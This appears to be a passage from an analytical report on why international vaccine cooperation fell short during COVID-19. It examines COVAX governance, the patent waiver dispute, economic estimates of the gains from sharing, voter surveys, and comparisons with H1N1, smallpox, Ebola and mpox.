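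The membership of COVAX's committees gives some support to this view. In March 2021 its public documents listed 464 people, of whom only 63 represented governments. About four in five of those 63 came from countries that paid for their own vaccines. Another 16 people represented charities and other civil society groups. But a list of members does not show who had the most influence, and many of the remaining members were scientists and officials from UN agencies.

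In *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator*, Moon, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) used public documents to trace how the whole partnership was run. Seitz cites their study alongside other critics who thought large private donors and companies had too much say while governments' role shrank. Most people interviewed for *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* (2025) also thought COVAX lacked transparency and accountability. Some private-sector interviewees disagreed because they thought contracts already held everyone to account. Minutes of COVAX meetings showed lasting confusion about how it related to Gavi's board.

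Contracts can do that only for people who can read them. *The devil's in the detail* cites a finding by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, that only 6 percent of vaccine contracts were public and just one had been published in full. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* (2023) argues that companies' contracts, prices and delivery schedules should all have been published. The schedules would probably have been the most useful, since a health minister could have seen which customers were being served first and planned a vaccination campaign around the real delivery dates, though this would not have given the minister any power to get doses sooner.

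Norway and South Africa, which chaired the council of governments, commissioned an outside evaluation of the Accelerator in July 2022. The evaluators had three months and drew on more than 100 interviews and 71 survey responses, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*. They concluded that "a different model for pandemic response will be needed in future", as Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reported. According to Seitz, the evaluators also found it unclear who answered to whom. Organisations such as Gavi and the Global Fund often helped allocate money that they then received.

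The evidence on competition for money is mixed. The Accelerator raised $24.2 billion, and the evaluators credited it with attracting extra funds. But its branches competed with one another, and the one meant to strengthen health systems stayed badly underfunded, even though vaccines are of little use without people to give them. In December 2022 the WHO's own COVID-19 plan was still $436.5 million short, a gap equal to less than 2 percent of what the Accelerator had raised. Donors might not have given the WHO that money even if the Accelerator had never existed.

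There is good evidence that COVAX was hard to understand and hard to hold to account. It is much harder to estimate how many fewer doses it delivered as a result, because there was no simpler organisation doing the same job at the same time to compare it with.

### The patent dispute

The dispute over vaccine patents is a better place to look for forum shopping. *The Intellectual Property and Public Health Regime Complex* (Fernández and Heinzel, 2025), a report for the research project ENSURED, examines three organisations with a claim to handle the issue. It draws on official documents and 11 interviews, mostly with officials and staff of organisations involved.

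| Organisation | Its part in the issue | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Enforces an agreement, known as TRIPS, that requires patents to last at least 20 years | Decides by consensus, so a few members can block a change |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Runs 28 treaties on patents, trademarks and similar rights | Members can outvote rich countries, but about 95 percent of its income comes from fees paid by users of its services |
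| WHO | Advises on how patents affect access to medicines | More open to campaigners and poorer countries, but cannot change patent rules |

TRIPS already let a government license a local company to make a patented product without the owner's consent. But such a licence has to serve mainly the domestic market, so it does not help a country with no factories that can make the product. WTO members created an exception for exports in 2003, and countries have used it only once.

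In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. Another 63 countries later co-sponsored the request. The EU led the opposition and argued that the real obstacles were a lack of factories, trade restrictions and shortages of materials. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. The EU then made a counter-proposal, and the final deal of June 2022 closely resembled it. The deal covered only vaccine patents and only developing countries, and China agreed not to use it. Talks on extending it to tests and treatments failed in 2024.

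Fernández and Heinzel conclude that overlap has often made the system work worse. They find that rich countries usually steer discussion of public health away from the WHO and towards narrower debates about patents at the WTO and WIPO. The EU did this openly in the Pandemic Agreement talks, when it objected to language on intellectual property and said such rules belonged in those two bodies. Poorer countries also choose their forum. In 2004, when rich countries were seeking stricter patent rules at WIPO, Argentina and Brazil used WIPO to promote the needs of developing countries.

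However, forum shopping does little to explain why the waiver stalled. Its supporters went to the WTO because only the WTO could suspend its own rules, and its opponents blocked it there. Merging the three organisations would have helped only if the new body could overrule the EU, and the EU would have been unlikely to join on those terms.

It is also unclear how many extra doses an early waiver would have produced. A patent describes an invention, but a factory also needs the maker's unpublished know-how, which a patent waiver alone would not have supplied and which can take months or years to transfer. In 2021 the WHO and its partners set up a centre in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, the type sold by Pfizer and Moderna. Both companies declined to license their technology to the centre, so its scientists had to work out the process from public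 information. The centre did not produce COVID-19 vaccines at scale.

Kavanagh and Singh argue that governments should have made companies share this know-how from the start. This might have been politically easier than sharing doses, because a government could have kept its own supply while helping others make theirs. They add that no international body brought governments together to choose between this approach and COVAX's, or to combine the two. If overlap did harm here, it probably did so by letting everyone avoid that decision. But rich governments that opposed sharing technology in one forum would most likely have opposed it in any other.

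### Would one body have secured more doses?

*Financing Vaccine Equity* (Agarwal and Reed, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether a different buyer could have done better. It compares when governments signed contracts directly with manufacturers and when the first doses arrived. On average, low-income countries signed five months later than high-income ones. The analysis covers 367 contracts and allows for differences between vaccines. The table gives the estimated delay for low-income countries, in months.

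| | All contracts treated alike | Contracts signed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from signing five months later | 2.16 | 4.12 |
| Delay whatever the signing date | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Total delay | 3.61 | 5.57 |
| Share due to signing later | 60% | About 75% |

The date mattered more in 2021 because the queues were long by then. Export restrictions and rules that made factories serve domestic customers first may explain the delay that did not depend on the date.

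COVAX signed vaccine contracts late because it lacked money. It was allowed to order vaccines before regulators approved them, but it had only $300 million when it began in June 2020 and $2 billion that December. It did not reach about $10 billion until June 2021. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank had money to lend, but would not finance purchases of unapproved vaccines.

This is the clearest harm from divided responsibilities during the pandemic. A single body with the banks' money and COVAX's freedom to take risks could probably have ordered months earlier. But governments can fix this by changing the banks' rules, without merging any of the bodies. The World Bank has been preparing a scheme to finance purchases before approval, according to the Center for Global Development's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line*.

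Earlier orders might still have brought fewer doses than these estimates suggest. Agarwal and Reed warn that rich countries could have outbid a buyer that ordered earlier while supplies were short, in which case early orders would only have raised prices. COVAX made its first commitment in June 2020, to the Serum Institute, but India's export halt delayed the doses.

A unified body could have changed what rich governments did only if it had stopped them from buying separately. Alter and Raustiala explain that such bodies are rare because countries with the power to block them often prefer the existing rules, and because a new institution usually overlaps with old ones. In the pandemic, any government that could afford its own contracts could have refused to join.

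EU members ordered vaccines through a single buyer, the European Commission. Joint buying prevented some competition between members, but it also gave them a stronger claim on doses that other countries needed. A global buyer would have had as strong a claim only if rich governments had let it buy for everyone, but they were already buying for themselves.

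## Why did the self-interest case for sharing vaccines fail to persuade?

Rich governments kept buying vaccines for themselves even though economists, health officials and some of their own leaders told them that sharing was in their own countries' interest. The health argument was that a virus left to spread in unvaccinated countries would keep mutating until a variant escaped the vaccines and came back to the countries that had them. The economic argument was that countries without vaccines would buy less from rich countries and send them fewer parts and materials, so rich economies could not fully recover on their own.

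### How an outbreak abroad shrinks a rich economy

*The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021), the best-known version of the economic argument, modelled 65 countries with 35 industries in each.

The model starts with how many people catch the virus and how many recover each day. Recovery takes two weeks on average. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 1 million are infected, 900,000 can still catch the virus, and each infected person would pass it to 1.2 others on average if nobody were immune. About 771 people then catch it that day and 714 recover, so the outbreak grows. People who have to work close to others catch it more often than people who can work from home.

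The model then turns infections into lost output. Sick people cannot work, and healthy people spend less on things like restaurants and travel. The estimate of the fall in spending comes mainly from credit card data in Turkey.

Trade spreads these losses to other countries. The researchers used tables showing how much each industry buys from every other industry at home and abroad, and assumed that factories need their inputs in fixed proportions. In their example, a company makes 100 cars a day with 400 workers and 400 tyres. If 50 workers are sick, it still has enough people for 87 cars. But if its supplier sends 300 tyres, it can make only 75 cars, however many workers it has.

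In the model, 41 countries, including China and Russia, have vaccines, and the rest have none at first. Once a country vaccinates everyone, any remaining losses come from abroad, through weaker exports and missing imports.

### How the estimates shrank

The January 2021 paper covers three scenarios. The lowest figure in each range includes only the effect of weaker demand for exports, while the highest is based on the assumption that an industry short of an imported input cannot get it from another industry.

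| What happens in poorer countries in 2021 | Loss to the world | Loss to rich countries | Rich countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccines and no lockdowns | $2.9–4.3 trillion | $0.5–1.6 trillion | 17–37% |
| No vaccines, and lockdowns when hospitals fill up | $1.5–6.1 trillion | $0.2–2.6 trillion | 14–42% |
| Half the population vaccinated by the end of the year | $1.8–3.8 trillion | $0.4–1.9 trillion | 22–49% |

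The famous figure of a $9.2 trillion loss comes from a check described in a footnote, not from the paper's main results. The main estimates ignore any input that makes up less than about 3 percent of what an industry buys. The check includes these small inputs, so a shortage of one minor part can hold up a whole industry. Something like this happened in 2021, when a shortage of chips stopped car factories. But the $9.2 trillion figure also assumes that poorer countries get no vaccine all year and lock down repeatedly, and that their customers cannot find other suppliers.

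The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, paid for the study through its research foundation. ICC's *The Economic Case for Global Vaccination* (2021) listed among its key findings that rich countries stood to lose up to $4.5 trillion, 166 times the $27.2 billion that the ACT-Accelerator still needed. In April, Çakmaklı and colleagues used a different cost, $38 billion, the price of the 2 billion doses COVAX wanted.

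Neither sum would have vaccinated the world. COVAX aimed to vaccinate a fifth of the population, but the researchers measured the losses against a world in which every country had vaccinated everyone. They later estimated that vaccinating everyone would cost about $190 billion, which would cut the return from 166 times the cost to about 24 times. Even $190 billion could not have bought enough doses in January 2021, because factories had not made them yet.

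The researchers had warned that firms would adapt, which would probably reduce the losses. Their later versions let prices change and firms switch suppliers. In November 2022, Çakmaklı and colleagues estimated that under a realistic roll-out, rich countries lost about 0.6 percent of their pre-pandemic output, or $460 billion. That is close to the bottom of the January range for a gradual roll-out and about a tenth of the $4.5 trillion the ICC had publicised.

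By July 2024, Çakmaklı and colleagues were comparing $338 billion in lost spending with the $190 billion cost of the vaccines, which they called a 178 percent return. That figure is the first number divided by the second, so rich countries' gain after paying for the vaccines would be 78 percent. In the same version of the paper, world output falls by nearly 1 percent if rich countries vaccinate only themselves, and they bear 15 percent of the loss. Their share is roughly $130 billion, less than the vaccines would cost. The model leaves out deaths, illness and the risk of new variants, so sharing could still have been a bargain, but trade alone no longer makes an overwhelming case for it.

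### The IMF's $50 billion plan

In *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic*, written for the IMF in May 2021, Agarwal and Gopinath set out a plan to vaccinate at least 40 percent of people in every country by the end of that year and 60 percent by the middle of 2022. The plan would cost $50 billion, of which donors would give at least $35 billion. About $30 billion of the total was for tests, treatments, other health measures and preparing to deliver vaccines. Governments would also donate a billion surplus doses in 2021, which Agarwal and Gopinath thought they could do while still putting their own people first.

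"A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic", an IMF staff paper, estimated that its plan would bring $9 trillion in benefits by 2025, with more than 40 percent going to rich economies. Rich governments would collect about $1 trillion in extra tax, so the plan was possibly "the highest-return public investment ever". But the $9 trillion came from earlier IMF research on the global gains if the whole fight against the virus went better, and the plan might have delivered only part of that.

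Governments missed the vaccination target by a wide margin. Even by the end of 2022, low-income countries had not given enough doses to cover 40 percent of their people.

### What happened to rich economies

Rich economies recovered faster than most forecasters expected. Their output grew by more than 5 percent in 2021, compared with the IMF's January forecast of 4.3 percent. This does not refute the model, because heavy government spending supported the recovery, and these economies might have grown even faster if everyone had been vaccinated.

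The shortages the model predicted did appear. They spread from car chips to many other goods within a year and contributed to the highest inflation in decades. But vaccine sharing could have prevented only some of the shortages, because people stuck at home were buying more goods than usual, and China, which the model counts as vaccinated, kept locking down whole cities in 2022.

Nobody can separate the loss caused by unequal vaccination from the effects of everything else that happened in those years. If it was about 0.6 percent of output, a household with an income of $50,000 lost the equivalent of $300. Such losses add up to a large sum across an economy, but few voters would have noticed their own or traced it to a shortage of vaccine in Africa.

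### A benefit that arrived whoever paid

Even if rich countries would gain as a group from sharing vaccines, each could still be tempted to free ride. The ICC calculated that if the United States gave $10 billion to the ACT-Accelerator, it would protect up to $1.34 trillion of its own output, a return of 134 to one. But that calculation counts the benefit of the whole $27.2 billion in funding as a return on the American $10 billion alone.

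| Country | Given by 15 January 2021 | Estimated gain if the ACT-Accelerator was fully funded |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing, with $4 billion being finalised | $45–1,378 billion |
| Japan | $227 million | $11–316 billion |
| Germany | $677 million | $14–248 billion |
| Britain | $1,081 million | $8–146 billion |
| Norway | $436 million | $1.4–32 billion |

If the high estimates were right, even Norway would have come out ahead by paying the full $27.2 billion itself, but under the low estimates only the United States would have. A finance minister who doubted the high estimates could therefore reasonably wait for the United States to pay.

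But free riding does not explain how much each country gave. Countries that stand to gain little have the most reason to wait for others, yet Norway gave almost twice as much as Japan, which stood to gain at least eight times as much. Norway's long record of generous giving to global health probably explains its contribution better than any calculation about trade. These donations also came before the study, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

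A government can avoid the free-rider problem by trading its doses for something that only it receives. In January 2021, after Germany asked Taiwan for help with a shortage of car chips, Taiwan asked Germany for help getting vaccines. A deal like that gives both governments a reason to act, but most countries waiting for vaccines had nothing to offer that was needed as urgently.

### A dose at home or a dose abroad

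The economic models measured the cost of sharing in dollars, but in early 2021 the main drawback was that a country's own citizens would wait longer for vaccines. Suppose a government has a million doses, which would save 1,000 of its own citizens if used at home. If it sends them abroad, they would save 2,000 foreigners and, by making a new variant less likely, perhaps 50 of its own citizens. Sharing would save about twice as many lives, but a government that cares only about its own people would keep the doses.

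The calculation changes once the most vulnerable people at home are vaccinated. If giving another million doses to healthy young adults at home would save only 30 citizens, even a selfish government should send those doses abroad. The self-interest case was therefore weak for the first doses and much stronger for surplus doses later in 2021. It was also strong for giving money, because paying for factories or for COVAX's orders did not have to take a dose from anyone at home. COVAX nevertheless ended 2020 with a funding gap of $7.8 billion, according to *COVID-19 vaccine apartheid and the failure of global cooperation* (Brown and Rosier, 2023). Its initial budget equaled 0.42 percent of the G20 countries' stimulus spending.

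Brown and Rosier argue that governments acted selfishly mainly because they answer to voters at home and think in the short term. They also blame weak leadership and the influence of drug companies. Their point about voters fits an April 2021 survey in which 67 percent of Americans wanted enough vaccine for people in the United States even if people in developing countries had to wait longer.

However, the governments that shared vaccines were not consistently less accountable to voters than those that did not. India is a democracy, and it exported tens of millions of doses while most Indians were waiting. China exported even more, and its leaders faced no election, but it also had very few infections at home, which made waiting less dangerous. Brown and Rosier trace what governments said and did rather than comparing more and less accountable ones. Their evidence therefore shows that leaders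 put their own citizens first, but not that elections made them do it.

### Why promises to share later were hard to trust

Many governments said they would share vaccines once they had protected their own people. Such promises are prone to what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the plan a government thinks best when it makes a promise may no longer seem best when it has to keep it. A government that expects to finish vaccinating adults by July can sincerely promise its spare doses for August. By August, it may want to keep those doses for teenagers, boosters or a new variant.

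Suppose a country promises 10 million doses to others but will keep them if a new variant appears, which has a 50 percent chance of happening. The countries waiting for the doses can expect 5 million on average, but they will get either all 10 million or none. They will get none if the variant appears, which is when they need the doses most.

According to Brown and Rosier, only 29 percent of the doses that donors had announced for COVAX's poorer members had been shipped by November 2022. Some of that gap reflects falling demand, since by then many countries had more vaccine than they could use. The slow deliveries of 2021, when Britain sent less than a quarter of what it had pledged, are better evidence of a broken promise. Contracts made the problem worse, because manufacturers often did not let governments donate or resell the doses they had bought.

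Agarwal and Gopinath anticipated this problem and asked for money and doses up front instead of commitments. A government could also have given COVAX its place in a manufacturer's queue, so that the doses never reached the government's warehouses and it had no chance to change its mind.

Distrust between rich countries did similar damage. They were all supposed to get some of their vaccine through COVAX, but once a few had signed their own contracts, the others feared being left short and did the same. This resembles an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma, because some governments might have stayed with COVAX if they had been confident that everyone else would.

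### Was nobody safe until everybody was?

In July 2020 nine political leaders, including Canada's Justin Trudeau and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa, called for fair sharing of vaccines under the slogan "None of us is safe until all of us are safe". The slogan was not literally true, because vaccinated people were much less likely to die of COVID-19 whether or not people in other countries had been vaccinated. Voters in rich countries could see this by the summer of 2021, and it remained true after the Omicron variant spread.

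The timing of the variants also weakens the argument. Of the five that the WHO has classed as variants of concern, four, including Delta, first appeared in 2020, before any country had vaccinated many people. Sharing vaccines could not have prevented those four, though it might have slowed Delta's spread. Scientists first reported the fifth, Omicron, from southern Africa in November 2021, when most Africans were still unvaccinated, but nobody knows where it arose or whether more vaccination would have stopped it. The warning still had some substance, because Omicron went on to infect huge numbers of vaccinated people in rich countries.

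Even a government that believed the warning about variants had little reason to donate doses on its own. If the chance of a dangerous variant in the coming year is 20 percent, and one country's donation prevents 0.5 percent of the world's infections, the chance falls to about 19.9 percent. The donor shares that benefit with every other country. Fear of variants also gave governments a reason to stockpile boosters, and rich countries were giving third and fourth doses when fewer than 20 percent of people in low-income countries had received a first.

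### What voters said they would accept

Leaders who kept vaccines at home may have misjudged their voters. Roope, Barnett and colleagues (2021), in *Is There Broad-Based Support in High-Income Countries for COVID-19 Vaccine Donation?*, surveyed 8,209 people in Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States in late 2020. In each country, between 48 and 56 percent wanted their government to give poor countries some of the vaccine it had bought. Across the sample, about 41 percent would have given at least a tenth, and 20 percent would have given nothing. Sixty-four percent of people on the left favoured donating some, as did 51 percent of people on the right.

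The question did not mention that people at home might have to wait, and hardly anyone had been offered a vaccine yet. This probably explains why the answers look so much more generous than those of the 67 percent of Americans who wanted their own country supplied first. A person can hold both views by wanting to donate some doses after people at home have had theirs.

Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, tested how strong this preference was. In April 2021 they showed 1,751 Americans pairs of people and asked which person should get a vaccine. Being American raised a person's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, about as much as having a high instead of a low risk of serious illness. When the choice was between an American and a foreigner, respondents picked low-risk Americans 52 percent of the time and high-risk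 foreigners 49 percent of the time, so a large enough difference in need could cancel out the preference for Americans.

The same people then chose between international agreements to share vaccines.

| Change to the agreement | Effect on support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Costs each American household $20 instead of $1 | −18 |
| Includes 170 countries instead of 20 | +11 |
| Distributes vaccines by the number of people at risk instead of by ability to pay | +11 |
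| Has rich countries pay more than poor ones, instead of paying for everything | About +7 |

In a second survey that autumn, Nair and Peyton asked 4,214 Americans to choose between pairs of agreements, with the costs given in billions. An agreement under which the United States paid $25 billion for American-made vaccines won about 60 percent of its comparisons. With foreign-made vaccines, it won 49 percent. Spread across about 120 million American households, $25 billion is roughly $208 each, ten times the amount that had cut support so sharply in April. People seem to mind a cost much less when they do not see their own share of it. These percentages overstate support, however, because an average agreement wins half its comparisons even if many people would prefer no agreement.

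Nair and Peyton also tested the self-interest case directly. People read one of five messages, or none, before answering questions about American support for global vaccination. The effects are given in standard deviations. For comparison, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about 1 standard deviation.

| Message | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Vaccinating the world costs little and brings large economic benefits | 0.16 |
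| It prevents new variants | 0.12 |
| Poor countries have received very few doses | 0.11 |
| China and Russia are using vaccines to win influence | 0.09 |
| The United States has succeeded against diseases such as AIDS | 0.08 |

The economic message did best, but it closed only about a sixth of the gap between the parties, and its lead over the message about inequality could easily be due to chance. So the self-interest case persuaded people a little when they heard it, but hardly more than an appeal to fairness did.

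People's choices about where to send vaccines also suggest that self-interest was not their main concern. In late 2021 researchers asked 1,532 Americans and 1,587 Taiwanese to choose vaccine recipients from pairs of imaginary countries. Both groups favoured countries with more infections, which could reflect sympathy or fear of variants. But they favoured countries with more deaths too, by 13 points in the United States and 10 in Taiwan, and deaths do not make a country more likely to produce a variant. Taiwanese respondents favoured countries that had diplomatic relations with Taiwan by 13 points. Very few countries do, so respondents may have wanted to reward loyalty. Americans slightly preferred countries without formal ties to the United States.

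### Why governments did less

The American government eventually gave away more doses than most of its voters had asked for. A tenth of the roughly 1.2 billion doses it had reserved would have been 120 million, and by late 2021 it had given away about 275 million. But it sent very few in the first half of that year, when they would have done the most good and when most Americans wanted to be vaccinated first.

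Support for sharing was also widespread but weak. In Nair and Peyton's second survey, 38 percent of people who had read no message said they would sign a petition asking Congress to spend more on COVID-19 aid abroad. Only about a sixth of them followed the link to send it, or roughly 6 percent of everyone asked. Others may have reached the petition in ways the researchers could not track. Even so, a politician could expect few votes for donating vaccines and a lot of anger from people who had to wait longer for a dose.

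American voters wanted other countries to contribute, which no president could guarantee. Survey respondents rejected the agreement 54 percent of the time when the United States paid three-quarters of the cost, and 60 percent of the time when it paid all of it. If voters elsewhere felt the same way, each government had to wait for the others before it could be sure of support at home.

Drug companies, by contrast, had a lot at stake and lobbied hard. Brown and Rosier think this helps to explain why rich governments did so little to make the companies share their technology, though they admit to inferring much of the influence because the meetings were private. The most popular form of aid that Nair and Peyton tested was buying the patents, which, unlike the waiver debated at the WTO, would have paid the companies.

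In March 2022, Congress dropped $5 billion for the global COVID-19 response from a bill in a dispute over how to pay for COVID-19 spending at home. Americans had plenty of vaccine by then, so Congress faced no pressure to keep scarce doses for them. About five months earlier, the typical survey respondent had wanted the United States to pay 30 percent of a $50 billion global programme, or $15 billion, but few voters complained when Congress dropped the money.

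## How can the explanations be told apart?

In 2020 almost every suspected cause of weak cooperation was present at once. The United States had a nationalist-populist president who did not want to lead, its relations with China were hostile, both governments blamed foreigners, and the WHO could not enforce its rules. Governments also wanted scarce supplies for their own people. We therefore can't determine from the pandemic alone how much each cause mattered.

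Drezner (2020) concludes in *The Song Remains the Same* that President Woodrow Wilson's influenza during the 1919 Paris peace talks did not cause the instability of the 1920s and 1930s, as some scholars believe, because much the same would have happened without it. Wilson gave in to harsher French demands after he fell ill, but he had already kept Republican senators out of his delegation, and they were reluctant to join his League of Nations whatever his health. The equivalent question for COVID-19 is whether governments would still have hoarded vaccines if the United States had had a different president or been on better terms with China.

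Earlier epidemics can help tell the explanations apart because some of the causes were absent from them. But six causes, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, and there have been only a handful of comparable epidemics.

### Swine flu under a friendlier government

The most useful comparison is with H1N1, a new strain of influenza that doctors first detected in Mexico and California in April 2009. The WHO had much the same powers then as in 2020, because the 2005 Regulations had been in force for two years. In 2011, a review committee reported in the WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* that the Regulations' most important structural weakness was their lack of enforceable sanctions.

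In 2009, Barack Obama had just become president and favoured working through international institutions, and the United States and China were on better terms than in 2020. If populism, rivalry or an unwilling leading power was the main reason rich countries hoarded COVID-19 vaccines, they should have shared vaccines much better in 2009.

*Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) found that industrialised countries bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could make in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The United States ordered about 250 million doses for 300 million people, and Canada ordered 50 million for 33 million. In July 2009, the WHO's vaccine advisers had warned that a few industrialised countries would have most of the world's supply for the next year, according to *The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE) on Immunization*.

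Allies distrusted one another too. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Canada chose a Canadian supplier because it feared that other governments would ban exports. None of these governments was populist or saw the others as rivals.

On 17 September 2009 the United States promised to give the WHO a tenth of its vaccine. Production then fell behind, and on 28 October the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said the donation would have to wait until all Americans at risk had access to it. She announced that 25 million doses were ready to ship on 11 January 2010, after 61 million Americans had been vaccinated. The first donated doses to reach a developing country arrived in Mongolia that month, about three months after vaccination began in the United States.

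All the vaccine that the WHO distributed arrived after the first peak of the disease, according to Porter, Goldin and colleagues in *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?* Each country could typically start with enough for 2 percent of its people. By November 2010, 78 million doses had reached 77 countries. The WHO had wanted to cover 10 percent of the roughly 2 billion people in 95 countries, but it received enough for only about 4 percent. The donors were only partly responsible, since 44 of the 77 countries had delays in licensing or importing the vaccine, and negotiations over liability for side effects also took time.

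By some measures, the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines went better than that of the flu vaccine. COVAX's first delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, about ten weeks after the United States began vaccinating, and COVAX delivered 910 million doses that year. Even at two doses per person for COVID-19 and one for flu, that was enough for almost six times as many people as the flu doses that were shared.

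The need was also far greater during COVID-19. H1N1 killed an estimated 284,000 people in its first 12 months, according to *PIPDeploy*, while the WHO puts excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19 at nearly 15 million. Poor countries wanted less flu vaccine once they knew the disease was mild. But mildness should also have made it easier for rich countries to share. The French government bought 94 million doses, but only about 5 million people accepted the vaccine, and the government tried to sell the rest.

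Fidler noticed that rich countries pledged donations only after learning that the virus was mild and that one dose was enough for an adult, which doubled their supply. In May 2010 he predicted that they would guard their vaccine even more closely in a severe pandemic. His prediction deserves more weight than most explanations of the COVID-19 response because he made it a decade earlier. But he was too pessimistic about institutions. The WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses and vaccines in 2011, and COVAX went well beyond anything that existed in 2009.

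Voters' preferences hardly differed between the two pandemics. *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries in the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (Kumar, Quinn and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 2,079 Americans in early 2010. More than three-quarters thought the United States should donate at least a tenth of its vaccine. The paper describes the results as support from both parties for timely donations, but this overstates how many people wanted to donate promptly. Of those willing to donate anything, 45 percent wanted to send doses at once, so that people at risk in poor countries would get them at the same time as people at risk at home. That is about 38 percent of everyone asked, and the American shortage was nearly over by then.

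Other kinds of cooperation went better in 2009. Countries with cases shared virus samples without demanding anything in return. The WHO and its partners developed the first candidate vaccine viruses within 32 days of the emergency declaration, and sent more than 3 million courses of antiviral drugs to 72 countries. A few governments suspended flights from Mexico, and more banned pork imports for no good medical reason, but there was nothing like the border closures of 2020. Better politics may partly explain the difference. The virus itself may too, because it had reached several countries within days and soon proved mild, so closing a border would have achieved little.

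### Smallpox, Ebola and mpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that hostile powers can cooperate on health. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a global campaign and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The United States showed little interest because it was backing a rival campaign against malaria. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* reports that for several years the smallpox programme had a budget of no more than $200,000 a year and a handful of staff.

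President Lyndon Johnson changed course in 1965 and backed smallpox eradication. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and fighting smallpox was a cheap way to repair it. The Cold War had not eased much, but the American and Soviet governments now competed by contributing to the same programme. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses in all, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. The United States spent $32 million on smallpox eradication and had been spending $15–20 million a year to keep the disease out, so the savings covered its contribution in about two years.

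The programme's American director, Donald Henderson, also kept disputes private. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, he settled the matter quietly with Soviet officials and publicly credited their country with starting the campaign. The United States and China did almost the opposite in 2020. But Henderson had an easier task, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had smallpox at home, and sending vaccine abroad did not make their own citizens wait.

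The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was similar in that respect. It killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. President Obama sent nearly 3,000 troops to support the response in Liberia, while Britain led the foreign effort in Sierra Leone and France in Guinea. China sent hundreds of medical workers. In September the UN Security Council unanimously called the outbreak a threat to international peace, only six months after Russia annexed Crimea.

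This help came late. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August, and the largest contributions came only when rich countries began to fear the disease would reach them. American leadership also didn't stop dozens of governments, including Australia and Canada, from restricting travel against the WHO's advice.

Mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, makes the answer less clear. When it spread through Europe and the Americas in 2022, rich countries vaccinated people at risk, while African countries, where the disease had circulated for decades, received almost no vaccine. In August 2024 the WHO declared an emergency over a new outbreak centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rich countries had few serious cases of their own, and several held vaccine stockpiled in case of a smallpox attack. The Biden administration promised a million doses.

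Yet Congo's first shipment, about 99,000 doses from the EU, did not arrive until 5 September. The WHO's new sharing scheme made its first allocation, of 899,000 doses for nine countries, in November. The African Union's health agency had said the continent needed about 10 million. Donors were cautious, but waiting for approvals caused part of the delay. Congo had approved the vaccines only in June, and Gavi and UNICEF usually don't buy vaccines until the WHO has approved them, which it did in September.

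### Which causes vary with the outcome?

The table compares these cases with two periods of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the entries are judgements that another researcher might make differently.

| | Smallpox, 1967–77 | H1N1, 2009–10 | Ebola, 2014–15 | COVID-19, 2020 | COVID-19, 2021 | Mpox, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government willing to lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
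| Nationalist populist in the White House | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hostility between great powers | High | Low | High with Russia, lower with China | High | High | High |
| Leaders blaming foreigners for the disease | Little | Little | Little | A lot | Some | Little |
| WHO able to compel governments | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Many overlapping health bodies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
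| Rich countries short of the same goods | No | Yes, until early 2010 | No | Yes | Yes, until about mid-2021 | No |
| Help for poorer countries | Large and successful | Late and small | Late, then large | Poor | Late, then large | Late and small |

Hostility between great powers does not explain how well countries cooperated. It was high during the smallpox campaign, which succeeded, and low during H1N1, when rich countries bought up the vaccine. The American government was willing to cooperate in both successes, but it was also willing during H1N1, in early 2021 and during the slow response to mpox, so its willingness was not enough.

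Shortage at home fits best. Rich countries held back vaccine while their own people were waiting for it, and they were much more generous when they had plenty or when the help did not involve scarce goods. Mpox is the exception, because help was slow even though there was no comparable shortage. Rich countries may also need a pressing reason to act. In 2014 they feared Ebola, and in the 1960s the United States wanted to improve its reputation and save money. By 2024 few people in rich countries feared mpox. But the idea that they need such a reason comes from the same cases it is meant to explain, so only another outbreak could test it properly.

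An unwilling American government, a populist president and widespread blaming of foreigners appear together in 2020 and in no other case, so the table can't show which of them reduced cooperation. The Ebola outbreak of 2026 may eventually help. The disease is similar to that of 2014, but this time the United States had left the WHO and cancelled most of its health grants abroad. However, the war in eastern Congo would make the two outbreaks hard to compare.

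The WHO was unable to compel governments in every case compared, so this weakness cannot explain why some responses went better than others. It could still have affected all of them. There is no case in which the WHO had more power, so the comparison cannot show what a stronger WHO would achieve.

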